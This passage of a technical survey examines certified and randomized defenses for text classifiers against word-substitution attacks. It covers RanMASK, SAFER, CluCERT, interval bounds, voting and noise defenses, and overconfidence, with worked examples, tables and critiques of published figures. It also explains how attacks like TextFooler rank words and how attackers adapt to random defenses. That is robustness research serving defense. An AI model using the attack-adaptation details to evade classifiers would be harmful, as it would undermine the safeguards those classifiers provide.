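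That extra word depends on an approximation. The true $\beta$ varies with the positions the attacker picks, and Zeng and colleagues estimated it by averaging over random positions. The estimate was close to $p_c(X)$, so they used $p_c(X)$ instead. But an attacker doesn't pick positions at random. In a review where "charming" and "clever" express the praise, copies that show either word are more likely than average to get the right label, so $\beta$ for those positions would be higher than $p_c(X)$. A strict guarantee would need the highest $\beta$ for any choice of positions, or simply $\beta = 1$.

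The vote share is also an estimate, because nobody can run the classifier on every possible copy. Zeng and colleagues replace it with a standard lower confidence limit. If 800 of 1,000 copies get the correct label, the 95% limit is about 78%. Smoothing certificates for text therefore hold only with high probability over the random copies.

Zeng and colleagues reported that, with 90% of the words hidden, they could certify more than half of AG News items against any change to five words. On SST-2, whose items are single sentences, the certificates covered two words, and a classifier was hard or impossible to train with 90% of the words hidden. *MaskPure* (2024), which proposes a related defense, lists RanMASK's accuracy and median certificate on AG News at several masking rates. The last column is the largest certificate that the inequality above could give for a 44-word text if the classifier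 labeled every copy correctly.

| Words hidden | Accuracy | Median words certified, as published | Largest possible, 44 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |

Raising the masking rate from 40% to 90% lowers accuracy by about five points, which more than doubles the error rate. The five published medians for rates from 40% to 80% are each exactly one word above the maximum the inequality allows. At 40%, for example, a copy hides a single changed word only 40% of the time, so the guaranteed vote can't exceed one half. The consistent gap of one word suggests a difference in counting. If it also applies at 90%, the median there would be four words instead of five.

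RanMASK's certificate covers any change to the given number of words, even one that changes the text's meaning. If an attacker turns "a charming film" into "a dull film", a classifier certified against one change must still label it positive, which would be wrong. In the journal version of the paper, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) restrict the definition to altered texts that keep their true label. But the inequality is unchanged, so the classifier's label still can't change when a few decisive words do.

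### Smoothing for other edits and larger models

SAFER and RanMASK assume that a text keeps its length and word order. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) extended smoothing to substituting, reordering, inserting and deleting words. They treated each operation as a change in the order of the embeddings, their values, or both, and chose a type of random noise to match.

For insertions, Text-CRS adds bell-curve (Gaussian) noise to the embeddings. The standard result for such noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, is that the prediction can't change while the total shift of the embeddings stays below

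$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the top two labels and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, $R$ is $0.84\sigma$. In the two-number embeddings used earlier, "clever" at (2, 1) and "smart" at (4, 1) are 2 apart, so covering that swap would take a $\sigma$ of about 2.4. Noise that strong often moves "clever" farther than the distance to "smart". As with masking, a larger guarantee requires the classifier to work on a more damaged text.

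For substitutions, Text-CRS uses noise that makes close synonyms more likely than distant ones, while SAFER draws every word in the set with equal probability. Zhang and colleagues tested LSTM networks and BERT on AG News, Amazon and IMDB, and reported an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. That average covers other operations as well as synonym swaps.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies predictions against up to a certain number of edits, each of which may substitute, insert or delete any word. It makes random copies of a text only by deleting words. This also covers insertions, since a copy that drops an inserted word can match a copy of the original. Earlier deletion methods dropped words at the same rate from every text, but AdaptDel sets the rate by length, because a long text can lose a larger share of its words and still show what it is about.

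Substitutions don't change the length, so the original and altered texts have the same deletion rate $\psi$. If a share $\mu$ of the original's copies gets the correct label, the share after $r$ substitutions is at least

$$\mu - 1 + \psi^r$$

because $\psi^r$ is the probability that a copy drops all $r$ changed words. With $\mu = 0.95$, deleting 90% of the words certifies five substitutions and deleting 95% certifies eleven. At the higher rate, an IMDB review of 208 words keeps about ten, which may be enough to recognize its sentiment. A 20-word sentence keeps one. A single rate for both would either weaken the certificate for the review or ruin the sentence.

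Insertions and deletions change the text's length and therefore the rate, which makes the proof harder. Huang and colleagues consider the worst classifier consistent with the observed share of correct labels. They find its score by solving a knapsack problem in which the items are the possible copies.

On four language tasks, they report that the median certified region contains up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. For a 200-word text and a vocabulary of 30,000, an increase of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only about five more substituted words, because each additional substitution multiplies the number of possible texts by about a million.

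*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies a five-step smoothing method to ChatGPT-3.5, an older commercial language model that a defender can query but not retrain.

1. Ask a language model which words matter most, and drop the others.
2. Make 1,000 copies of the shortened text, replacing random words with similar ones from WordNet and other word lists.
3. Convert the copies into vectors, group them by similarity, and keep only the largest group. This is meant to remove copies whose meaning has drifted.
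4. Classify the remaining copies and take a majority vote.
5. Compute the number of certified word changes from the vote, using a bound like RanMASK's.

The table gives the average number of certified changes over 2,000 examples per dataset. SelfDenoise is an earlier method in which a language model fills in the hidden words, and GSM8K is a set of math word problems. Both rival methods also took the shortened texts as input.

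| Dataset | RanMASK | SelfDenoise | CluCERT without grouping | CluCERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.38 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain over SelfDenoise comes from how CluCERT replaces words, since grouping the copies adds only about 0.1 words. CluCERT is also about 6.8 times as fast, because looking up a synonym takes far less computation than generating one with a language model. It still classifies up to 1,000 copies of each text, which is expensive with a model that charges per query.

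The certificates are weaker than they look because they count changes to the shortened text, while an attacker edits the original. Swapping one word in the original could change which words the language model keeps, and so change several words in the shortened text. Wang and colleagues also replace the true risk factor with the vote share, as Zeng and colleagues did, which assumes that the attacker's choice of positions is unrelated to the model's prediction.

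Another gap in the proof is its assumption that two texts produce identical copies whenever the changed words are among those replaced. This is true for RanMASK, which replaces every hidden word with the same blank. But CluCERT picks replacements that resemble the hidden word, so "clever" and "cunning" may get different ones. Certification on the math problems is also doubtful, because a model certified against any one-word change would have to keep its answer when "three" becomes "four".

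CluCERT did better than competing defenses against ordinary attacks on Vicuna, an open language model, and these results don't depend on its robustness proof. TextBugger attacks succeeded on 29.8% of AG News items with CluCERT and 47.1% with RanMASK, and CluCERT's clean accuracy was two points higher.

### Interval bound propagation

The first certified defenses against word substitutions computed bounds on the network's output directly, without using random copies of the input. They appeared in two 2019 papers, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* by Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* by Huang, Stanforth and colleagues.

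Interval bound propagation starts with the smallest upright box around a word's embedding and those of its synonyms. Each number in the embedding then has a lowest and a highest possible value. For a unit that computes $\sum_j w_j x_j + b$, where each $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the lowest possible output is

$$b + \sum_{w_j \ge 0} w_j l_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j u_j$$

To calculate the lower bound of a layer's output, the program multiplies each positive weight by its input's lower bound $l_j$ and each negative weight by its input's upper bound $u_j$. Exchanging $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the output's upper bound. The program repeats this for every layer until it reaches the logits. If the lower bound of the correct class's logit is above the upper bound of every other class's logit, the prediction is certified against all combinations of the listed word swaps.

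In this example, "clever" is again at (2, 1), "smart" at (4, 1) and "cunning" at (3, 4). The network has two units, $u = x_1 - x_2$ and $v = x_1 + x_2$. Like many networks, it replaces a negative $u$ with zero, then computes the score $v - u$.

| Quantity | clever | smart | cunning | True range | Computed range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u = x_1 - x_2$ | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 to 3 | −2 to 3 |
| $v = x_1 + x_2$ | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 8 |
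| $u$, with negatives set to 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Score $v - u$ | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 to 7 | 0 to 8 |

If the classifier labels a text positive whenever the score is above 1, it labels all three words positive. But the computed range goes down to 0, so the method can't certify the word.

Part of the slack comes from corners of the box, such as (2, 4), that match no word. The rest comes from treating $u$ and $v$ as unrelated. The lowest computed score combines $v = 3$, which occurs only with "clever", and $u = 3$, which occurs only with "smart". After the first layer, the computed ranges are 1.25 times as wide as the true ones, and the range of the score is 1.6 times as wide. Another layer would add more slack to these ranges, so the limits for a deep network can become too wide to prove anything.

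Defenders reduce the slack by training the network on the computed ranges, so that it learns weights that keep those ranges narrow, but this lowers accuracy. Bouri and Saoud (2025) report in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* that training with interval bounds lowered the clean accuracy of a CNN on IMDB from 89.7% to 81.7%. For a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions, it fell from 89.1% to 77.6%.

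Loose bounds are a serious problem for BERT, whose standard version has 12 layers. BERT also splits rare words into fragments, so swapping a word can change the number of input vectors, while the original interval methods need one embedding per word. Later researchers derived bounds for larger recurrent networks and for Transformers such as BERT, but Zhang and colleagues note that these still limit the number and size of the layers. Randomized smoothing has no such restriction because it needs only the classifier's labels. However, it has to classify many copies of the text, whereas interval bounds take about as much computation as a couple of ordinary passes through the network.

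### Growth bound matrices

Bouri and Saoud limit how fast the output can change. For a network layer $F$ with inputs $x_j$ and outputs $F^i$, a growth bound matrix $M$ contains a number for each pair that is at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the allowed region:

$$\left|\frac{\partial F^i}{\partial x_j}(x)\right| \le M_{ij}$$

If a swap changes each input $j$ by $\delta_j$, output $i$ can change by at most $\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j|$. In the small network above, the slope of the score never exceeds 1 for the first input and 2 for the second. Replacing "clever" with "cunning" changes the inputs by 1 and 3, so the score can change by at most $1 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 3 = 7$, and it actually changes by 5.

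During training, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the entries of $M$ to the loss, which pushes the network toward smaller slopes. They derive $M$ for CNNs, LSTMs and S4, a newer type of network for long sequences. One pass through the IMDB training data took 25 seconds for a BiLSTM, compared with almost five minutes for interval bounds. The CNN's clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.2%.

Certifying a text requires checking that the largest possible change is too small to overturn the prediction, and Bouri and Saoud don't report how many texts pass this test. They describe an IMDB result of 84.3% as certified robust accuracy, but it is the accuracy after a particle swarm attack. For the BiLSTM, they also computed the matrix only for the last step in each reading direction, so it doesn't limit how far a swap near the middle of a review can shift the network's memory before that step.

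With BERT on IMDB, Bouri and Saoud report that their method has 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, 1.5 points below its clean accuracy and twice FreeLB++'s 45.3%. However, most of the rival scores match those in the 2021 benchmark, which set its own limits on the attacker, while the new method was tested against TextFooler's default settings on 500 reviews. The network they trained takes its embeddings from BERT. The matrix doesn't limit how much a word swap changes BERT's output, so the 90.6% accuracy is not certified.

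Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extended the method to curvature, the rate at which the slopes themselves change. With $T_{ijk}$ as an upper limit on the second derivatives, their bound on the change in output $i$ is

$$\sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

The formula can't be tighter than the one it extends, although they describe it as a tighter guarantee. $M$ already limits the slope everywhere in the region, so the first sum is a valid limit by itself, and the second can only add to it. A curvature term would help if the first sum used the slope at the original text, which is usually smaller than the maximum. Penalizing curvature during training could still make a network more robust, regardless of what the formula proves.

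The "certified" results for S-GBT, which covers CNNs and LSTMs, are again accuracies under attack, and they count only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack. The earlier tests appear to have counted all texts, judging from Bouri and Saoud's description. The last column of the next table therefore multiplies S-GBT's score by its clean accuracy to make the results comparable. The attack is particle swarm search, and Yahoo is a set of questions on ten topics.

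| Data and model | Matrix only: clean | Matrix only: attacked | S-GBT: clean | S-GBT: attacked, as reported | S-GBT: attacked, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo, CNN | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

Bouri and colleagues report that S-GBT gains 23.4 points for the CNN on Yahoo. On the common basis, this gain becomes a loss of about 10 points, and S-GBT also scores lower in the other three rows. By the same calculation, it scores lower in every case under PWWS and a genetic attack. Much of the loss comes from clean accuracy, which fell by 9.5 points for the CNN on Yahoo and by 10.8 on IMDB.

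### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

For one classifier and one set of allowed changes, the measures have a fixed order:

$$\text{certified} \;\le\; \text{accuracy against the best possible attack} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under a given attack} \;\le\; \text{clean}$$

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a defense's accuracy against all allowed word swaps, since a certificate may fail for a text that no attack can break, while accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, since the attack may miss a successful swap. A defense with 60% certified accuracy could therefore be stronger than one with 80% accuracy under TextFooler, but these two numbers aren't enough to tell which is better.

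The sets of allowed changes also differ. Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews for SAFER with BERT. SAFER's published scores under TextFooler are much lower, at 39.5% in the 2021 benchmark and 9.5% in Bouri and Saoud's table of BERT defenses. These scores don't contradict the certificate, because it covers only SAFER's listed synonyms and TextFooler can use others. The benchmark also averaged the copies' logits, whereas the certificate applies to a vote.

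Results for interval bounds show a similar mismatch. Ye and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 79.74% on IMDB for Jia and colleagues' CNN, while Bouri and Saoud measured 75.9% accuracy under the PWWS attack for the same type of defense. Accuracy under attack can't be lower than certified accuracy when the trained model and the allowed swaps are the same, so the two tests must have used different trained models, different allowed swaps, or both.

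Certified scores aren't always comparable. A SAFER certificate can cover every word in a review, but only for swaps from a list of synonyms, while a RanMASK certificate covers any replacement of a handful of words. SAFER's guarantee is therefore more useful against attacks that use many ordinary synonyms, and RanMASK's against attacks that make a few unpredictable changes. The FreeLB++ training method, which leads the benchmark, provides neither kind of certificate, so its score of 45.3% under TextFooler on IMDB has no guaranteed minimum.

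## Majority voting and randomness as defenses

SAFER and RanMASK classify many randomly altered copies of a text, then either average the logits or take a majority vote. In the 2021 benchmark, switching from averaging to voting raised SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%. Much of that gain probably comes from hiding the scores that the attack relies on. Randomness in several other defenses also misleads the attacker's search.

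### What an attacker learns from a vote

With $n$ random copies $X_1, \dots, X_n$ of a text, averaging gives class $c$ the score

$$\bar z_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} z_c(X_k)$$

where $z_c(X_k)$ is the logit for that class on copy $k$. Softmax turns these averages into probabilities. Voting instead gives each class the share of copies that receive its label, and the attacker sees those shares as the probabilities.

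This example uses 100 copies of the same review, "A charming film with a clever script", with invented scores. The margin in the table is the positive logit minus the negative logit, averaged over the copies. Suppose the random changes are mild, so each copy's own margin is within 0.5 of that average.

| Text submitted | Average margin | "Positive", by averaging | Votes for and against "positive" |
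|---|---|---|---|
| A charming film with a clever script | 3.2 | 96% | 100 to 0 |
| A *cute* film with a clever script | 0.8 | 68% | 100 to 0 |
| A charming film with a *crafty* script | 1.9 | 87% | 100 to 0 |
| A *cute* film with a *crafty* script | −0.5 | 37% | 0 to 100 |

With averaging, the attacker sees that "cute" lowers the probability by 28 points, keeps that swap, and then finds "crafty". With voting, neither swap has a visible effect by itself. TextFooler keeps the original word if no replacement lowers the score, so it never submits the two swaps together. Its word ranking also fails, as it does when a service returns only labels.

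An attacker learns more from a divided vote. If 70 copies vote positive and 30 negative, a swap that changes ten votes shows up in the score. Voting therefore hides the most when the random changes are too mild to make the copies disagree.

### The 2021 comparison

Li and colleagues tested both methods on AG News with 100 copies per item. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler.

| Defense | Clean | Averaging | Voting | Gain from voting |
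|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 78.6% | 46.8 points |
| RanMASK, 5% of words hidden | 94.5% | 21.5% | 68.6% | 47.1 points |
| RanMASK, 90% of words hidden | 91.7% | 37.9% | 47.9% | 10.0 points |

With voting, SAFER would have led the benchmark, 27 points ahead of FreeLB++. RanMASK with 5% masking hides about two words of an average news item, yet with voting it beat FreeLB++ by 17 points. Voting added much less at 90% masking, where the masked copies disagree more often.

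Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the near-unanimous votes, which force a score-based attacker to work from labels alone. They expect voting to help in practice, but they consider it unfair to compare voting defenses with others while the literature lacks effective attacks on votes. They recommend averaging instead for anyone who wants to show that a new defense works.

The certificates of SAFER and RanMASK apply to the majority vote, so averaging the outputs instead tests a different classifier from the one with the guarantee. This is a good reason to report voting results for SAFER and for RanMASK with heavy masking, but not for RanMASK with 5% masking, which hides too little of the text to certify anything.

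Another reply is that a deployed service may reveal only labels, so an attacker couldn't read averaged scores. However, the operator could then run ordinary BERT once and return only its label. An attacker would learn as little as from a 100-to-0 vote, and the operator would need about a hundredth of the computation. To show that voting adds protection beyond hiding scores, a test would have to hide the scores of every defense and use an attack that needs only labels.

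Averaging and voting almost always produce the same label when nearly all copies agree, so an attacker who had the underlying classifier could compute the averages privately, use them to guide the search, and submit only the finished text to the voting system. SAFER's accuracy against such an attacker would probably be closer to 31.8% than to 78.6%, though no one seems to have tested this.

### AdvFooler: noise inside the model

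*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced AdvFooler, which leaves the text unchanged and adds small random numbers to the model's internal vectors at every layer. It draws new noise for each query. The defender doesn't retrain the model or classify extra copies of the text, and chooses the noise level by how much it lowers clean accuracy.

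The noise disrupts the attacker's word ranking. In the worked example of TextFooler, deleting "charming" lowered the probability of a positive label to 0.71, and deleting "clever" lowered it to 0.80. If noise gives each reading a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.1, the difference between the two readings has a typical error of 0.14, which is larger than the true gap of 0.09, so the attacker ranks the two words in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. In one of Hoang and colleagues' news items, the noise made "Yesterday" look more important than "Airlines".

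Hoang and colleagues followed the benchmark's limits on the attacker. The table gives their results for BERT. The "attacked" columns show accuracy under TextFooler, and the last column shows the time needed to classify the IMDB test set.

| Defense | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | IMDB, clean | IMDB, attacked | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 36.8% | 92.1% | 11.9% | 75 s |
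| FreeLB | 95.1% | 49.9% | 92.3% | 28.9% | 75 s |
| RanMASK | 90.1% | 54.6% | 92.6% | 35.8% | 1,752 s |
| SAFER | 94.4% | 46.7% | 92.1% | 50.5% | 1,772 s |
| AdvFooler | 93.7% | 50.1% | 91.9% | 49.1% | 77 s |

AdvFooler nearly matched SAFER on IMDB in less than a twentieth of the running time. It also works when combined with other defenses. Adding it to a model trained with FreeLB raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 49.9% to 63.2% on AG News and from 28.9% to 50.3% on IMDB.

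These results make the defense look somewhat better than it is. Hoang and colleagues tried adding the noise in five places, and accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB ranged from 25.6% to 49.1%. The main table gives the best of the five. They also list the loss of clean accuracy on AG News as 0.5 points, but their figures for the two models differ by 1.5 points.

### Random changes to the words

A random change to an altered text may undo a harmful word swap in the finished text, and it may also mislead the attacker during the search. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) ran tests that help to separate these effects, using SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews. They first made random changes to finished TextFooler texts, then attacked BERT again while randomly changing every text the attacker submitted.

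| Change to each text | Clean | Applied to finished texts | Applied during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| Random synonyms | 90.5% | 59.6% | 74.5% |
| Random added adverbs | 89.5% | 54.9% | 71.0% |
| Random words predicted by a language model | 86.2% | 57.2% | 67.6% |
| Translation into another language and back | 91.5% | 76.6% | 36.0% |

Random synonyms raised accuracy by 23 points on finished adversarial texts, and by another 15 points when they also disrupted the attack's search for word substitutions. Disrupting the search helped more under BERT-Attack, where accuracy rose from 11.8% to 35.2% on finished texts and to 68.5% when the defense was active during the attack.

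Translation scored best of the four changes on finished texts but gave no benefit during the attack, so testing on finished texts alone would have ranked the least useful change first. Wang and colleagues explain that the translation model is itself a neural network that an attacker can exploit.

*Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models* (Swenor and Kalita, 2022) describes a defense that splits a review into sentences and makes seven copies of each. It then makes five random changes to every copy, each of which corrects a word's spelling, replaces the word with a WordNet synonym or drops it. A majority vote over all the copies determines the label. A version that needs less computation draws 41 sentences at random and makes one change to each.

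On 100 IMDB reviews altered by TextFooler, accuracy rose from 1% to 83.2% with the first version and 80.2% with the second. On texts altered by PWWS, it rose from 0% to 81.8% and 79.2%, respectively. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 80%.

The gains are weak evidence of robustness, because Swenor and Kalita prepared all the altered reviews in advance against an undefended BERT. They also appear to have classified the defended copies with a different sentiment model, and Si and colleagues showed that changing the model alone stops most previously saved texts from working. It is also hard to explain why making ten copies of each sentence instead of seven lowered accuracy on one set of altered reviews from 79% to 50%, since extra votes should make the result more stable.

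### RSMI: noise and chosen masks

*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) combines noise with masking in a defense called RSMI. RSMI adds noise at three or four points inside the network, during both training and use. It also masks the few words whose embeddings affect the loss most, because an attacker is likely to have changed them.

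To classify a text, RSMI first takes a vote over five noisy predictions. If the result is too uncertain under a statistical test, RSMI makes 50 copies of the text, each hiding a random selection of the most influential words, and votes again. Moon and colleagues recognized that voting could give "a false impression" of robustness, so in their main tests they averaged the logits instead of taking the second vote, and they reported results with voting separately. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler with its default settings.

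| Data and model | No defense | Noise without masks | RSMI, averaging | RSMI, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 5.9% | 34.9% | 56.4% | 77.2% |
| IMDB, RoBERTa | 0.5% | 47.0% | 73.4% | 81.9% |
| AG News, BERT | 16.8% | 60.4% | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| AG News, RoBERTa | 23.9% | 66.4% | 74.1% | 86.1% |

RSMI's large gains don't depend on voting, and its clean accuracy stayed within about 1.6 points of the undefended models'. Hoang and colleagues obtained a similar result of 51.4% for BERT on IMDB under the benchmark's limits. Moon and colleagues didn't compare RSMI with FreeLB++, citing reports that FreeLB++ was hard to reproduce.

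Some of RSMI's advantage still comes from misleading the attacker, because the averaged scores contain noise. In one test, the two-stage procedure raised accuracy from 64% to 74.1%. Moon and colleagues say this is because it makes the best direction of attack harder to estimate.

They also tested masking without the noise or the two-stage procedure. The next table shows attack success rates, so lower is better for the defender. The number of copies is how many are averaged for each prediction.

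| Words hidden | Random, 1 copy | Random, 5 copies | Random, 10 copies | Random, 50 copies | Most influential words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 98.0% | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 76.6% | 90.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% | 83.1% |
| 3 | 70.1% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| 4 | 65.3% | 78.9% | 79.7% | 82.6% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 68.4% | 86.3% | 90.7% | 96.3% | 80.7% |

Averaging more copies helped the attacker in every row, even though it makes predictions steadier, which should help a defense whose robustness is real. Moon and colleagues concluded that random masking's robustness came largely from obscuring the attack. Hiding the most influential words involves no randomness in this test, so the small protection it provides is more likely to be real.

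The result applies to light masking, with at most five words hidden. Hoang and colleagues' tests of RanMASK on AG News agree with it. Under TextFooler, RanMASK's accuracy was 24.1% with 30% of the words hidden and 54.6% with 90% hidden, compared with 36.8% for undefended BERT.

Scores for random defenses vary widely between papers. Against TextFooler on IMDB, SAFER with BERT scores 23.8% in the paper by Moon and colleagues, 39.5% in the 2021 benchmark, 50.5% in the paper by Hoang and colleagues, and 88.1% in the paper by Wang and colleagues. Differences in the limits on the attacker, the number of copies, and how the copies are combined could all contribute.

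### Attacks fitted to random defenses

An attacker who knows that a defense is random can submit each text several times and average the answers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends a version of this, called Expectation over Transformation, for image classifiers. In the earlier example with "charming" and "clever", averaging ten readings of each text would cut the chance of ranking the two words wrongly from about 26% to 2%, but would take ten times as many queries.

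Hoang and colleagues tried this against AdvFooler on AG News.

| Model and attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT, ordinary attack | 36.8% | 35.2% |
| AdvFooler, ordinary attack | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| AdvFooler, averaged answers, same query limit | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| AdvFooler, averaged answers, ten times the limit | 41.0% | 40.5% |

Under the ordinary query limit, the averaging attack ran out of queries and did worse than the original attack. With ten times as many queries, it removed about two thirds of AdvFooler's advantage over undefended BERT. Hoang and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack is impractical. That is reasonable for a service that restricts queries, but an attacker with unrestricted automated access could send the roughly 22,000 queries that the higher limit allows for an average news item. For image classifiers, *Understanding the Robustness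 of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that averaging five or ten answers weakened random defenses even without extra queries.

Wang and colleagues tested their random-synonym defense, combined with a detector of altered texts, against an attacker that made several randomized versions of each candidate text and averaged their scores. Accuracy fell by only 1.9 to 7.4 points across four datasets and two attacks. But this is a weaker test than repeating the same query, because the attacker has to find texts that survive random swaps, which is harder than measuring one text's score accurately.

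Repeating a query doesn't help an attacker when the vote is unanimous, because the result is 100 to 0 every time. An attacker could instead prepare the text on another model and then use it against the defended one. Hoang and colleagues tested this with HotFlip, an attack that uses a model's gradients to choose its changes. On AG News, AdvFooler had 60.8% accuracy when HotFlip attacked the noisy model directly. When HotFlip attacked the same model without noise and the texts were transferred, accuracy fell to 48.3%, compared with 37.7% for undefended BERT. This drop shows that part of AdvFooler's higher score came from the noise disrupting the attack's search.

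RanMASK kept 85.3% accuracy in the same transfer test. This may overstate its robustness, because texts that barely fool one model often fail to fool another. A stronger transfer attack would keep replacing words until the first model misclassified the text with high confidence.

Decision-based attacks test voting most directly because they never use scores. For images, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, designed new attacks against groups of separately trained classifiers that vote. The attacks had full access to the models, and they measured 59.8% accuracy on a standard image set.

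No one appears to have published a decision-based attack on SAFER or RanMASK with majority voting, although suitable attacks exist. *TextHacker* (2022) describes one that learns from the labels returned earlier in the attack. *LimeAttack* (2023) reports that another such attack had some success against BERT trained with ASCC, but ASCC doesn't vote over copies.

The closest available result is for AdvFooler, which Hoang and colleagues tested with the attack that Maheshwary and colleagues designed. Accuracy under attack was 58.3% for undefended BERT and between 78.8% and 85.7% with AdvFooler, rising with the noise level. With AdvFooler, a wrong label may come from a single draw of noise, so the attack can restore too many of the original words and end with a text that the model usually classifies correctly. Hoang and colleagues ran each final text through the model five times and used the most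 common label as the result. An attacker could do the same during the search, which would prevent many of these false successes but require more queries.

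## Overconfident models that only look robust

A classifier without randomness can also mislead an attacker if its probabilities hardly change from one text to the next. Raina and colleagues produced this effect by changing a single number after training, which tripled DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler without changing its prediction for any given text. Some training methods have the same effect by accident. Raina and colleagues also found a low-compute way to tell these false gains from real ones.

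### Calibration and temperature

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) defines a classifier as well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Raina and colleagues' ordinary DeBERTa model was overconfident. Its average confidence on Rotten Tomatoes was 97.1%, but only 89.0% of its predictions were correct.

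With a temperature $T$, the softmax formula becomes

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a classifier gives two classes logits of 3 and 1, a temperature of 1 produces the usual probabilities of 88% and 12%. A temperature of 0.1 changes the logits to 30 and 10, which raises the first class's probability to 99.9999998%. A temperature of 10 changes them to 0.3 and 0.1, which lowers it to 55%. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025) notes that the predicted label is the same at every temperature above zero.

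Engineers normally use temperature to correct a model's confidence. They take labeled texts that the model did not train on, find the temperature that gives the correct labels the highest probability overall, and divide the model's logits by it from then on. An overconfident model needs a temperature above 1.

### What the attacker loses

The next table applies three temperatures to the invented scores for "A charming film with a clever script" from the worked example of TextFooler. It rounds results to single precision, a common computer number format that has no number between 0.99999994 and 1.

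| Text submitted | $T = 1$ | $T = 0.1$ | $T = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charming film with a clever script | 0.96 | 1 | 1 |
| the same without "charming" | 0.71 | 0.99987 | 1 |
| the same without "clever" | 0.80 | 0.999999 | 1 |
| the same without "script" | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| the same without "film" | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the attacker can still see that "charming" and "clever" matter, but "script" and "film" now look equally unimportant. At 0.01, all the words look equally unimportant and replacing "charming" with "cute" has no visible effect, so the search stalls as it does against a unanimous vote.

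Extreme underconfidence causes the same problem. Raina and colleagues also made a model with an average confidence of 50.00007%. Single precision has only about a dozen different values between 50% and that number, which means many changes to a text leave the score unchanged.

To measure the damage, they compared how the ordinary and overconfident models ranked the words of each text by importance. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.28 with PWWS's measure of importance and 0.29 with TextFooler's, but it varied widely between texts (the standard deviation was about 0.25), so for many sentences the overconfident model's ranking was close to random. Jin and colleagues showed how much weaker an attack becomes when it chooses words at random instead of using a good ranking.

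Raina and colleagues describe the attacker's signal as noisy. With two classes, however, temperature can't change how the attack ranks words in exact arithmetic, because at any temperature a smaller gap between the logits means a lower probability for the predicted class. The scrambled rankings on Rotten Tomatoes therefore probably come from rounding, which leaves many words tied.

### False gains, deliberate and accidental

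The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on Rotten Tomatoes under four attacks, averaged over several training runs. The second and third rows give results for the ordinary model with rescaled outputs.

| Model | Average confidence | Clean | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 89.0% | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Rescaled, very low temperature | 99.98% | 89.0% | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
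| Rescaled, very high temperature | 50.00007% | 89.0% | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Normalized gradients | 99.96% | 88.6% | 33.7% | 47.2% | 53.0% | 59.1% |
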